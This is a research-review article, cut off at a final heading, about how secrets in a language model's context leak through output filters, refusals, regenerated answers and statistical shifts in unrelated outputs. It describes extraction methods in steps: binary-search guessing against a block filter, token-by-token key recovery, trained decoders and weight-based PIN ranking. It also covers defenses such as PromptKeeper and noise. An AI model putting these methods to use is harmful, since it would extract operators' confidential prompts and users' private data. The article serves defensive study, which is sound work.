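Suppose an assistant's context contains a four-digit PIN, and a filter blocks any answer that includes it. A user who gets the assistant to write a different guess in each answer will trigger the block after trying about 5,000 of the 10,000 possible PINs, on average.

An answer can contain more than one number, though. If the assistant writes out 5,000 candidates, a block means the PIN is on the list, and a normal answer means it is one of the other 5,000. Either result eliminates half the candidates, so the next list needs only 2,500. Fourteen answers are enough to find any PIN, because the 10,000 possible PINs fall between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384).

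*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives a general lower bound of H/ℓ on the number of queries an attacker needs, where H is the uncertainty about the secret in bits and ℓ is the average number of bits each query leaks. A random four-digit PIN has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no signal leaks at most one bit, and only when both results are equally likely. A first guess at a single PIN leaks about 0.0015 bits, because the result is almost always "not blocked".

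Suspending users who trigger several blocks would interrupt the fast search but not the slow one, which triggers a single block, and by then the user knows the PIN. To stop the slow search, the operator has to limit the number of questions.

### Extracting data from a filter

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a filter can leak data that the model never learned. The paper studied filters that stop a model from reciting its training data, such as MemFree. If such a filter works perfectly, any run of words the model produces can't be in the training data. It is harder to show that a passage is in the training data, because the model may fail to produce it simply because it is an unlikely continuation. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that made the passage they were testing by far the most likely continuation. If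 the model still didn't produce it, the filter had almost certainly blocked it.

Researchers first tried this on GitHub Copilot, without knowing how its filter worked. They tested whether Copilot, with the filter on, could reproduce code added at different dates to tqdm, a popular open-source library. Copilot reproduced everything added after October 2021 and much less of the older code. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data in that month, which matched the date for other OpenAI models of the time.

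In a second experiment, the researchers built their own filter for GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. The filter blocked every run of 20 tokens that occurred in the training data, along with 1,000 private cryptographic keys that the models had never seen. Starting from the standard header of a key file, the attack tested candidates for the next token, kept the one that the filter blocked, and repeated this for each later token. It recovered about 90% of the keys, with a mean of 338,000 to 376,000 queries depending on the model. The success rate was almost the same for the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, as for one with 125 million, as one would expect if the information came from the filter.

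Protecting the model therefore doesn't stop the filter from leaking information. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that even if an operator trained the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect it, the filter would still reveal whether a record was on its list.

An n-gram filter on a system prompt can also leak the text it protects. The 5-gram filter that Zhang and colleagues tested returned an empty string after a match, so someone who knew four consecutive words of the prompt could test candidates for the fifth by seeing which one triggered the filter. Replacing the blocked text doesn't necessarily hide the match either. MemFree substitutes another token instead of refusing, but an attacker who knows which token to expect can notice the change.

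In 2024, ChatGPT users discovered part of a blocklist without any special method. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the chatbot with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Willison (2024) lists six of these names in *3rd December 2024* and notes that many belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The errors made the names conspicuous and led reporters to the complaints.

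### When the model itself refuses

A model can give the same signal without a filter. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told models to protect it and not to confirm or deny guesses. They then asked three of the models to repeat lists of random three-character strings. Some lists included the first three characters of the code.

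None of the models refused any of the 20 lists without the fragment. With the fragment, MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 of 20 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10, while Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every list. Changing the fragment's capital letter to lower case reduced the refusals to 3 for MiMo and none for DeepSeek, so the refusals also revealed information about capitalization. In some replies, MiMo left out the fragment and explained that it overlapped with confidential information, a confirmation that its instructions prohibited.

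Confirming a fragment is much worse than confirming a complete guess. A 16-character code of letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, far too many to guess, but only 238,328 possible three-character fragments, and an attacker can test many of them in one list. Serpa and colleagues tested a single fragment of a single code and did not try to recover the rest this way. An attacker would also have to repeat each list, because if the model refuses only 40% of the time when a list contains a matching fragment, a single try will miss the match 60% of the time. After five tries, the chance of missing it every time falls to about 8%.

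### Writing a new answer instead

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, argue that the user should receive an answer that looks the same whether or not the draft leaked the system prompt. Their defence works in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft y in answer to a question q, with the operator's system prompt p in place.
2. The software calculates the draft's mean log-likelihood M, which measures how predictable the draft was to the model. The probabilities are available from step 1, so this requires no extra run.
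3. It compares M with two bell curves that the operator has fitted in advance. One describes answers that leak the prompt, and the other describes answers written without it.
4. If M fits the second curve well enough, the user receives the draft. Otherwise the model answers the question again under a dummy prompt, and the user receives only the new answer.

The dummy prompt is similar in length and language to the real one but contains only generic instructions. Jiang and colleagues have the model write it using only its general knowledge of what system prompts look like, and then they adjust the length by hand.

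For a draft of n tokens, the mean log-likelihood is essentially

M = (1/n) × [log P(y₁ | p, q) + log P(y₂ | p, q, y₁) + … ]

A draft that recites the prompt usually has an M close to zero, because a model that is copying can predict each next token with high confidence. If g_leak and g_none are the heights of the two curves at M, the software calculates the likelihood ratio

Λ = g_leak(M) / g_none(M)

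and releases the draft if Λ is below a threshold τ. The operator sets τ by choosing α, the share of leaking drafts that the test may release:

Pr(Λ < τ | the draft leaks) = α

The test's null hypothesis is that the draft leaks, so a false positive is a leaking draft that the test wrongly clears. In filtering, the term usually means harmless text that the filter blocks. An α of 0.05 aims to limit missed leaks to 5%, but it doesn't limit how many harmless drafts the system replaces.

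Suppose, as a made-up example, that leaking drafts have an average M of −0.2, prompt-free answers average −0.8, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.15. With α at 0.05, the system releases drafts with an M below about −0.45, including 99% of the prompt-free answers. If the averages were closer together, the system would have to replace many more harmless drafts to keep missed leaks at 5%.

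### What counts as a leak in the test

Jiang and colleagues formally define a leak as any statistical dependence between the answer and the system prompt. Taken literally, this definition would make the defence useless, because operators write system prompts so that answers will depend on them, and an assistant could avoid leaking only by ignoring its instructions.

In practice, the test detects something narrower. The main text describes fitting the leak curve to the model's answers to real-world questions with the prompt in place, but the appendix describes fitting it to answers to questions designed to make the model recite the prompt in different languages. This probably explains how the assistant can keep following its instructions, because an ordinary answer shaped by the prompt doesn't look like a recitation. It also means that the 5% limit applies only to leaks that resemble recitation.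 A hint or a loose paraphrase may have a very different M, and the method doesn't limit how many of those get through.

Averaging can also hide a short leak. With the numbers above, a 400-token answer containing ten leaking tokens, enough for a name or a password, would have an M of about −0.79, almost the same as a harmless answer.

### Results against two attacks

Jiang and colleagues tested the defence on 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. The adversarial attack used 16 requests for the prompt, six of which asked for a translation. The ordinary-question attack was output2prompt. The table gives the average cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between the true prompt and what the attacker obtained from Llama-3.1-8B, with α = 0.05.

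| Defence | Adversarial requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Screening and rewriting the questions | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Secrecy instruction | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Embedding filter with regeneration | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The last row is the baseline, because an attacker scores 73 or 83 even when there is no prompt to steal. Under adversarial requests, PromptKeeper removed the attacker's entire advantage over that baseline, while the embedding filter removed about 70% of it. One reason is that the embedding model was trained mainly on English text and could miss a prompt translated into French. The average BLEU score, which measures word overlap, fell from 31.0 to 1.2 for adversarial requests with PromptKeeper, compared with 0.3 when there was no prompt.

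Ordinary questions were harder to defend against. PromptKeeper removed about three quarters of the attacker's advantage on Llama and somewhat less on Mistral 7B. On Mistral, the attacker's score fell from 91.5 to 86.8, against a baseline of 83.5. The attacks came from earlier work, so these results don't show how PromptKeeper would handle an attacker who knew about the test and asked for a short leak inside a long, unpredictable answer.

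A smaller experiment compared regeneration directly with refusal. The system prompt told an assistant to draft emails of at most 100 words. To find the limit, the attacker asked the assistant to ignore its task and repeat a sentence stating a limit, with guesses ranging from 20 to 200. When the system blocked detected leaks by returning nothing, it returned nothing for guesses near 100 and repeated the sentence for the others, at every value of α tested. With regeneration, it repeated the sentence every time.

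In the second case, the user receives a sentence containing the correct limit but learns nothing from it, because the assistant would have repeated any number the user gave it. A filter that searches for the secret value would block that harmless sentence, and the block would reveal the limit. The experiment used only one prompt and one kind of question, but it demonstrates the principle clearly.

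### Could a user notice the switch?

Jiang and colleagues claim that a regenerated answer is indistinguishable from one given when no leak occurs. That holds for requests whose answer doesn't depend on the operator's instructions, such as repeating a sentence. It is doubtful for others, because regenerated answers come from a model that wasn't given the operator's prompt. If a shop's prompt tells its assistant to always answer in rhyme, a user could combine a guess about the refund limit with an ordinary question about shoes. A reply in plain prose would suggest that the guess had caused the answer to be regenerated.

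The paper's evaluation supports this objection. To measure how well an assistant follows its prompt, the researchers had GPT-4 write questions whose answers would differ markedly depending on whether the model had seen the prompt. An attacker could use similar questions to find out which prompt is in use.

Even small changes to a system prompt can measurably change a model's answers. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied only the system message given to five small open models. They used the method from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares many answers from two sources to see whether they differ by more than chance. The method detected a difference in 10 of 15 comparisons. For three of the five models, adding a system message of a single space was enough. When the researchers compared 36 models with themselves under identical conditions, the method never reported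 a difference. However, it needs many answers, so a user would have to send the suspicious question repeatedly, and a single regenerated answer might not stand out.

Token counts may also reveal that the service has switched to a dummy prompt. Many services report how many input tokens they processed, and Wang and colleagues used these counts to detect hidden prompts on third-party services. To hide the switch from someone who can see the counts, the dummy prompt would need exactly as many tokens as the original.

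Response time may also reveal that an answer was replaced, but the PromptKeeper experiments didn't measure it. *Time Will Tell* (2024) found a strong correlation between a model's running time and the number of tokens it generated. If the model writes a 400-token draft in five seconds, discards it and writes another of the same length, the user waits ten seconds instead of five. An operator could hide the difference by generating both the draft and a replacement for every question, at about twice the cost.

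Jiang and colleagues also describe a version for streamed answers, which tests the text as it grows and continues under the dummy prompt as soon as it detects a leak. This avoids restarting the answer, but the user has already seen the words before the switch. The model also has to process the dummy prompt before continuing, unless it has already done so. *Mirage* (2026) explains that users of a streaming service can measure both the wait for the first token and the gaps between later ones, so a pause mid-answer could be noticeable.

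If a defence uses the same prompt throughout, an attacker can't detect a switch between prompts. *ProxyPrompt* (2026) replaces the operator's prompt with a proxy that preserves the assistant's function but is useless to anyone who extracts it. It protected 94.7% of 264 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defence.

### Leaks that pass the test

The parameter α applies to one draft at a time, so an attacker who keeps trying will probably get a leak past the test eventually, as with any imperfect filter. Regeneration makes the leak harder to recognise, because the other attempts may return the dummy prompt. The dummy looks like a real prompt and stays the same across attempts, so an attacker who trusts consistent answers could mistake it for the real one.

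Answers that pass the test individually can still reveal the prompt in combination. In the experiment with ordinary questions, the attacker combined 64 pieces of text that had gone through PromptKeeper and scored 2.0 points higher on Llama and 3.3 higher on Mistral than with no prompt. Some of this advantage may come from individual leaks that the test missed, because the experiment didn't separate the two causes. But the method can't prevent accumulation, because it tests each draft separately from what the user has already received.

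### Where regeneration can be used

Jiang and colleagues evaluated PromptKeeper only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They expect it to work on larger models because neither the test nor the regeneration depends on model size. However, a larger model might follow its system prompt more closely, which would make a lapse easier to notice.

The operator also needs the log-likelihood of each token in the draft. Anyone who runs an open model has these values, but many companies rent a model through a service that provides only some or none of them. The researchers suggest estimating the missing values with a second model but leave this to future work.

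The third restriction matters most for other kinds of private data. The operator has to fit the two curves for each system prompt, which is practical for a prompt that stays the same for months. A retrieval system puts different documents into the context for every question, so the operator would have to fit new curves each time. An assistant that switches between a few fixed roles could store curves for each role, but stored curves don't help with a patient record that has just arrived.

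A generic dummy prompt also works poorly when the real context contains many facts. Suppose Marta's manager asks whether each team member has a health problem. If the HR assistant says "no" for everyone else but says it has no record of Marta, it reveals her health problem as surely as a refusal would. The operator could instead remove only the health note from the context. The assistant would then say "no" for Marta too, which protects her privacy but gives her manager a false answer.

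### Deciding from the question alone

Database researchers met this problem long before language models existed. Suppose a user has learned from a database that three employees' bonuses add up to €15,000, and now asks for the largest one. The database refuses to answer if the answer would reveal someone's exact bonus. That happens only when the largest bonus is €5,000, which means all three are equal, so the user can work out every bonus from the refusal.

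The solution is a simulatable auditor, a check whose refusals can be predicted from the earlier questions and answers. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, states that such auditors provably leak nothing about the actual data. In the bonus example, the auditor would refuse the second question whatever the largest bonus was, because one of the possible answers would reveal too much. The user learns nothing from the refusal because they could have predicted it.

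For the HR assistant, the equivalent rule is to refuse every question from a manager about a team member's health, even if that person has no health condition. The refusal about Marta then looks like all the others, and the assistant doesn't have to give anyone a false answer. The drawback is that it withholds many harmless answers.

This rule doesn't cover leaks that nobody asked for. A manager may ask only for next week's rota and get a draft that mentions Marta's epilepsy. The operator can't refuse all requests for rotas, so the system has to check the draft and write a new one if necessary. Without the health note, the model could put Marta on a night shift, so its new context needs to include her restriction on night shifts but not her diagnosis.

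## Secrets recovered from answers that never mention them

The filters and tests described so far all check a single answer, but a statistical leak may not be detectable in any one answer. Three studies from 2026 measured how much an observer can still learn about a secret from stories, lists of random numbers and routine emails.

### How small shifts add up

A transformer calculates the probabilities for the next token from its internal state at the last position in the text. This state is a long list of numbers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for a standard transformer with random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts lead to exactly the same state is zero. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no identical states. Changing a PIN in the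 system prompt from 4471 to 4472 therefore changes the state behind every token of the answer, even if the user has asked for a recipe.

The theorem doesn't say how large the change is, and it may be far too small to notice in one answer. As with the team event ideas in Marta's office, though, the evidence from many answers multiplies. For answers a₁, a₂ and so on from separate conversations, the evidence for the true secret s over a rival r is the product

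[P(a₁ | s) / P(a₁ | r)] × [P(a₂ | s) / P(a₂ | r)] × …

If each answer is 1.2 times as likely under the true secret as under a rival secret, twenty answers together favour the true secret by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. In practice the ratio varies, and some answers will favour the rival. But the logarithm of each answer's ratio is positive on average whenever the two secrets lead to different probabilities, so the combined ratio tends to grow with more answers.

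Odds of 38 to 1 are usually enough to decide between two candidates, but a four-digit PIN has 9,999 alternatives. After twenty such answers, an observer who started with no idea of the PIN would give the true one only about a 0.4% chance, and would need 51 answers to reach even odds. An observer who knew that the PIN was someone's birthday would need 33.

An attacker without the model's weights has to estimate these probabilities from samples of text. Morris and colleagues found that text alone can reveal enough about them to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

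Before anyone used the effect to recover secrets, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) described it in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and called it semantic leakage. When they told GPT-4o that a man liked yellow and asked for his job, it said he was a school bus driver. They gave 109 prompts like this to 13 models, with and without the irrelevant detail, and checked which completion was closer in meaning to that detail. If the detail had no influence, the completion from the prompt that included it would be closer half the time. For GPT-4o, it was closer 70% to 85% of the time, depending on how they measured similarity.

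### Stories that lean towards the secret, or away from it

Holtzman and West added secrecy to this design in their test of stories and secret words, where a random guess would identify the right story 50% of the time. They tried both the ordinary secrecy instruction and a stricter one that told the writer to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret.

| Model | Correct choices when told not to reveal the word | Correct choices when told to avoid all associations |
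|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

In these tests, each model read its own stories. Another model can be a better reader: Opus matched 86.7% of DeepSeek's stories correctly.

A score far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. Under the stricter instruction, the guesser picked the wrong GPT-5.4 story 91% of the time, so reversing its choices would have given the right story 91% of the time. The models had steered their stories away from the secret. When told to hide "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and then drives off at over ninety miles an hour.

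Sonnet's avoidance was even easier to spot because it usually reused the same setting. Under the stricter instruction, it set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those whose secrets were "violin" and "copper", but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

A reader can exploit avoidance, however, only by knowing or guessing that the model is avoiding something. When Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for conspicuous absences, it scored clearly above 50% only for Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%). The stricter instruction also worked well against a reader with no candidate word in mind. A guesser allowed 20 attempts named the secret word in 45 of 210 trials with the ordinary instruction, but in only 2 with the stricter one.

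Short jokes didn't leak, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and an answer that stays the same whatever the secret is can't reveal it. Longer jokes leaked in several models, but five-paragraph essays leaked only in Llama. Model size also affected the result. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, but the guesser was right 84% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version.

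Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and testing each pair in both orders, with each word as the secret, gives the 420 trials reported for most models. Each score therefore seems to come from only 15 stories, so the exact percentages need some caution, as a few very obvious stories could raise them considerably. When Holtzman and West repeated the test with 15 ordinary nouns, such as "panel" and "gear", scores for the four models that had leaked most fell to between 60% and 70%. The effect is real but depends on how distinctive the secret is.

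### Reading digits from a commercial model's answers

Passwords and account numbers have no theme, but they can still affect a model's choices. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tests this on eight commercial models, using only the text of their answers:

1. The researchers put a random number of their own in the system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it, and gave the model ordinary tasks such as listing random numbers or writing a recipe.
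2. They repeated this for 1,000 numbers, collecting ten answers for each number and task.
3. They fine-tuned a small language model, the decoder, to predict each digit of the secret from the answers.
4. They tested the decoder on answers that they had held back.

None of the eight models revealed its secret in 160 direct requests, but the decoder still recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it recovered the complete number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini. For eight-digit secrets, its best result was 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked almost nothing, and the decoder did no better than chance on their secrets of four or more digits.

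These are best cases, because the researchers report the most successful combination of task and decoder for each model and length. Nearly all the leakage came from requests for numbers of the same length as the secret. The decoder recovered almost nothing from open-ended writing and conversation.

The two-digit test was also easier because every test value had appeared in the training data. A real attacker could train on every value too, since there are only a hundred. The 82% for Opus is more impressive because the decoder had not seen those numbers before. That rate required choosing requests based on the digits already recovered, and with fixed requests it was 44%.

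### Inferring what an assistant remembers

The same study applies the method to personal facts. Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages for an invented user from the CIMemories benchmark, with a random selection of 15 facts about that user in its context. A decoder then judged from the messages whether each fact had been there. Its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was 0.319. A language model that looked for explicit mentions of the facts had an advantage of 0.058. (Guessing gives 0, and a perfect method gives 1.)

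One email about the user's productivity stated that the user had taken four days off to attend court, and both methods detected this. The context also included two books about adoption that the user had read. The email never mentioned them, and only the decoder detected them.

The decoder's frequent false alarms make its advantage of 0.319 less worrying. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but also wrongly reported 32% of the absent ones. The text judge wrongly reported only 2.4% of absent facts. At that false-alarm rate, the decoder detected 14.0% of the facts that were present and the judge 8.2%. Some of that difference may come from paraphrases, which a judge with broader instructions could have caught. The experiment also covers a single user profile, so it shows that such inferences are possible but not how often they would succeed for other people.

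In a separate test of personal agents, a deliberate attack recovered complete Social Security numbers in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus also wrote the number openly in 69 of its 70 trials, which a string filter could catch, while Gemini never wrote it openly.

### Ranking candidates with the model's weights

An attacker who can download the model doesn't need to train a decoder. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The system prompt contained a four-digit PIN and an instruction not to reveal it, and the user asked for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999. The attacker knew everything in the prompt except the PIN.

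To test a candidate PIN s, the attacker inserts it into the prompt, giving a context c(s), and feeds the model a list y that it has already written. The model doesn't generate anything new. It only reports how probable each of the list's T tokens would have been:

ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) × [log P(y₁ | c(s)) + log P(y₂ | c(s), y₁) + …]

The attacker adds up these scores over all the lists and picks the candidate with the highest total. Dividing by T gives every list equal weight, however many tokens it has. Each score is the same mean log-likelihood as in PromptKeeper's test, so both the defender and the attacker can use it.

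Bhardwaj and colleagues first removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. The attack then used about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN to rank all 10,000 candidates. The correct PIN ranked first in 24 of 50 cases and in the top ten in 42. It was in the top five in 36 cases, so the attacker could have opened a keypad that allows five attempts.

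In the earlier calculation, a factor of 1.2 per answer needed 51 answers to reach even odds. Reaching even odds with 20 lists takes a factor of about 1.6 per list, which roughly indicates how strongly the PIN affected these numbers. When the attacker had to choose between four PINs and no PIN, they chose correctly from a single list 77.2% of the time, and still more than 73% of the time with the strict filter.

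The attack worked only if the lists varied, as the stories did. When the user asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model wrote nearly the same list every time, and accuracy dropped to the 20% expected from guessing. The attack was also weaker on other models. In small tests, it recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B, although a single list from either model could still be used to tell a few known PINs apart much better than chance.

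This attack requires the weights of the model that wrote the answer. Phi and OLMo were much worse than Qwen at scoring Qwen's lists. Trained decoders transfer better between models. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage*, an attacker with no information faces 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret. A decoder trained on Opus reduced that to 4.2 bits for Opus's answers, and one trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced it to 4.9 bits for the same answers. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that an attack using a weaker model as a stand-in for the target succeeded up to 80% of the time against models that process both images and text.

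### Suppression

It may seem odd that a list of numbers can reveal a PIN it doesn't contain. One explanation is suppression, meaning that the model avoids the very value it was told to protect. *Inadvertent Context Leakage* defines it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

Suppression is 1 − P(secret)/P(uniform), where P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the secret and P(uniform) is the share expected from random choice, 1/10ᴺ. For example, random choice would produce a given two-digit number 1 time in 100. If the model produces the secret only 1 time in 400, suppression is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. Measured suppression was 0.63 for Opus and 0.69 for GPT-5.4.

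An observer can look for the gap this leaves. If a model produces 2,000 two-digit numbers, each should appear about 20 times, so chance is extremely unlikely to explain why 47 never appears. Models produce some numbers more often than others, so the observer first has to learn which gaps are normal for that model. A filter that deleted every 47 from the lists would leave the same gap.

A test with several numbers in the context supports this explanation. The researchers added other numbers of the same length without marking them as secret. In the models that leaked, the decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but never recovered the other numbers noticeably more often than chance. The models also wrote the protected number much less often than the others.

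Suppression and leakage were closely related across the eight models, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order). This correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three models that leak a lot, the correlation was 0.50, but three models are too few to establish a relationship. Opus suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more. Suppression may explain why some models leak and others don't, but it doesn't explain which of the leaky models leaks most.

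Suppression is probably not the only source of leakage. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-32B-Think at different stages of its training. Before any chat training, the model already leaked more than half of the information about a two-digit secret, leaving 2.91 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty. Later training reduced the remaining uncertainty to 1.37 bits.

Some models instead give a forbidden word a higher probability. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of a word that nine open models had been told not to mention. In most of them, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. The largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or none of this effect. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of having just read the word. Still, a secret that raises or lowers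 a word's probability gives an observer something to measure.

### Why stricter wording helped in one study and hurt in another

If models leak a secret by avoiding it, a more forceful instruction to protect it could increase the leak. *Inadvertent Context Leakage* tested this with two-digit secrets and five versions of the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of digits the decoder recovered, compared with 10% for guessing.

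| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64.3% | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Strict rule, with the secret at the end | 46.7% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Standard instruction | 43.3% | 42.0% | 70.3% |
| One short sentence | 5.4% | 17.0% | 69.5% |
| PIN in a memory file marked confidential | 4.5% | 8.3% | 65.6% |

Emphatic wording greatly increased leakage in Opus and GPT-5.4 but made almost no difference in Gemini. The researchers trained the decoders only on answers given under the standard instruction, so a low score could mean that the secret leaked in a form the decoders weren't trained to detect. This probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the casual wordings also produced almost no suppression in Opus. Each figure comes from only ten held-out secrets, so small differences between rows mean little.

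Bhardwaj and colleagues found that stricter wording reduced leakage from Qwen3-8B. With a plain instruction not to reveal the password, a single list of numbers was enough to pick the right password from five options 79.2% of the time. The rate fell to 60.0% with an instruction not to let the password affect the numbers, 50.4% with an instruction to act as if there were no password, and 44.0% with a warning of an audit for leaks.

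The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the instructions asked for different things. The long policy told Opus not to output, transform or confirm the value. A model can comply by avoiding the value, but the decoder can then detect that avoidance. Two of the three stricter instructions for Qwen3-8B asked the model to make its numbers independent of the password, which would stop the leak if the model could do it. The audit warning probably encourages this independence less directly.

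The two studies also used different models and attacks, and neither tested the other's wordings, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Neither study shows whether stricter or milder wording is generally safer. Still, 44.0% is more than twice the rate for guessing.

The story experiments fit the same explanation. When Holtzman and West gave models a word without asking them to hide it, the guesser picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. The ordinary secrecy instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of them, but made no difference for Opus, which scored 78% with or without it. Telling the models to avoid all associations made most of them overcorrect, so that the avoidance itself was detectable.

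Holtzman and West found that telling models to focus on a decoy word instead of the secret one worked better in some cases. In Llama's stories, detection of the secret word fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, while the decoy was detected 71% of the time. The decoy only partly protected the secret word with DeepSeek and Opus, and it had little effect on Sonnet.

### Real records and ordinary questions

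Most of the digit experiments favour the attacker because the context is short and labels one number as secret, the attacker knows how many digits it has, and the model's task is to produce numbers of that length. In practice, a customer's account number may be one of forty numbers in a file, with nothing marking it as secret.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage* includes a test closer to this situation. The researchers moved a two-digit secret from an explicit "secret code" line to a memory file about the user and surrounded it with other personal details. The share of secrets that the decoder recovered in full fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4, where 1% is chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, it was 54% before the change and 60% after it. A crowded context protects some models, but an operator can't rely on it without testing. (These rates start lower than the 100% reported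 for two-digit secrets partly because the decoder had never seen the secrets it was asked to recover.)

The attack also depends on the prompt naming a specific value to protect. The researchers expect less leakage from a general request for discretion, because it gives the model no such value to avoid.

Training a decoder takes many queries, but an attacker has to do it only once for each model. For two-digit secrets, 4,000 queries to Opus cost about $54 at August 2026 prices. The four-digit attack needed 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. Once the decoder was ready, that attack needed only one request per digit to the assistant that held the secret. Limiting each user's questions would therefore do little to stop this attack, although it would slow an attacker who has to collect many weak signals.

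The most worrying result for ordinary assistants comes from a test with questions that real users had sent to a chatbot. The researchers put a secret digit in the context and removed every digit from the answers. A decoder based on embeddings still identified the secret digit from Opus's remaining words 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, the length of the answers was the best clue. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, accuracy fell to chance. The test shows that masking every number in an answer leaves some of the information in place, but it covers only a single digit and 80 trials per model, so it doesn't show that anyone could recover a password from ordinary conversation.

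Newer models have replaced most of those tested in these studies. xAI retired both Grok models in May 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released successors to theirs. It is hard to predict whether the successors leak more. Larger models leaked more in the story experiments. According to the paper on the digit experiments, leakage may also grow with capability. Its evidence is a correlation across eight models between a chatbot ranking and how little a model's numbers vary. Leaving out either of two particular models makes the correlation statistically insignificant.

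### The secret inside the model, and adding noise

Even an instruction that weakens the trace leaves the secret in the model's internal state. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to read the PIN from Qwen3-8B's internal state as the model wrote the first token of a list. On PINs the probes had not seen, the best probe identified the first digit 97.8% of the time. Averaged over all four digits, the best probes were right about 80% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

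*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found something similar for forbidden topics. Llama-3.1-8B was told not to mention a concept, and only the answers that complied were kept. Probes still detected the concept more strongly than when the prompt did not mention it. At the last position in the text, which determines the next token, the effect was strongest in the early layers and faded in deeper ones. Averaged over all positions, it persisted through nearly the whole model, but that average includes the words of the instruction itself, so finding the concept there is unsurprising.

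A probe shows that information is available inside the model, not that it affects the answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested for an effect by altering the model's internal state. In one case, adding the pattern associated with a PIN made that PIN up to 80 percentage points easier to detect in the output, but most changes had little effect, and the average effect was about zero. The recovered PINs are therefore much better evidence of a leak than the probes are.

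The leak consists of small shifts in probability, so an operator could try to hide it by adding noise. Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the logits of the 22 tokens that Qwen3-8B uses to write numbers. At a standard deviation of 2, the noise typically multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 7. The attack recovered four of six PINs without noise, one at a standard deviation of 2, and none at 4.

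The comparison is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model ran at 16-bit precision without noise and at 8-bit precision with it. The main experiment is a fairer baseline because it used 8-bit precision without noise. At its 48% success rate, an attacker would recover at most one of six PINs about 13% of the time by chance, and none about 2% of the time. The stronger noise therefore probably helped, but the result for the weaker noise could easily be chance.

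Restricting the noise to number tokens kept the damage to other text fairly small. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.30 to 8.80 with the weaker noise and 10.27 with the stronger. Adding the same noise to every token raised it to 19.3 and 252, respectively. But perplexity on general text is a poor measure of whether the model can still copy an invoice total correctly, which a bank or shop would need to know. The targeted noise also does not affect word choice, so it would not hide a theme in a story. And an attacker can offset the noise by collecting more answers, unless the operator sets the noise level to meet a formal limit on the secret's total influence, as differential privacy does.

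## What has been proved about output filtering

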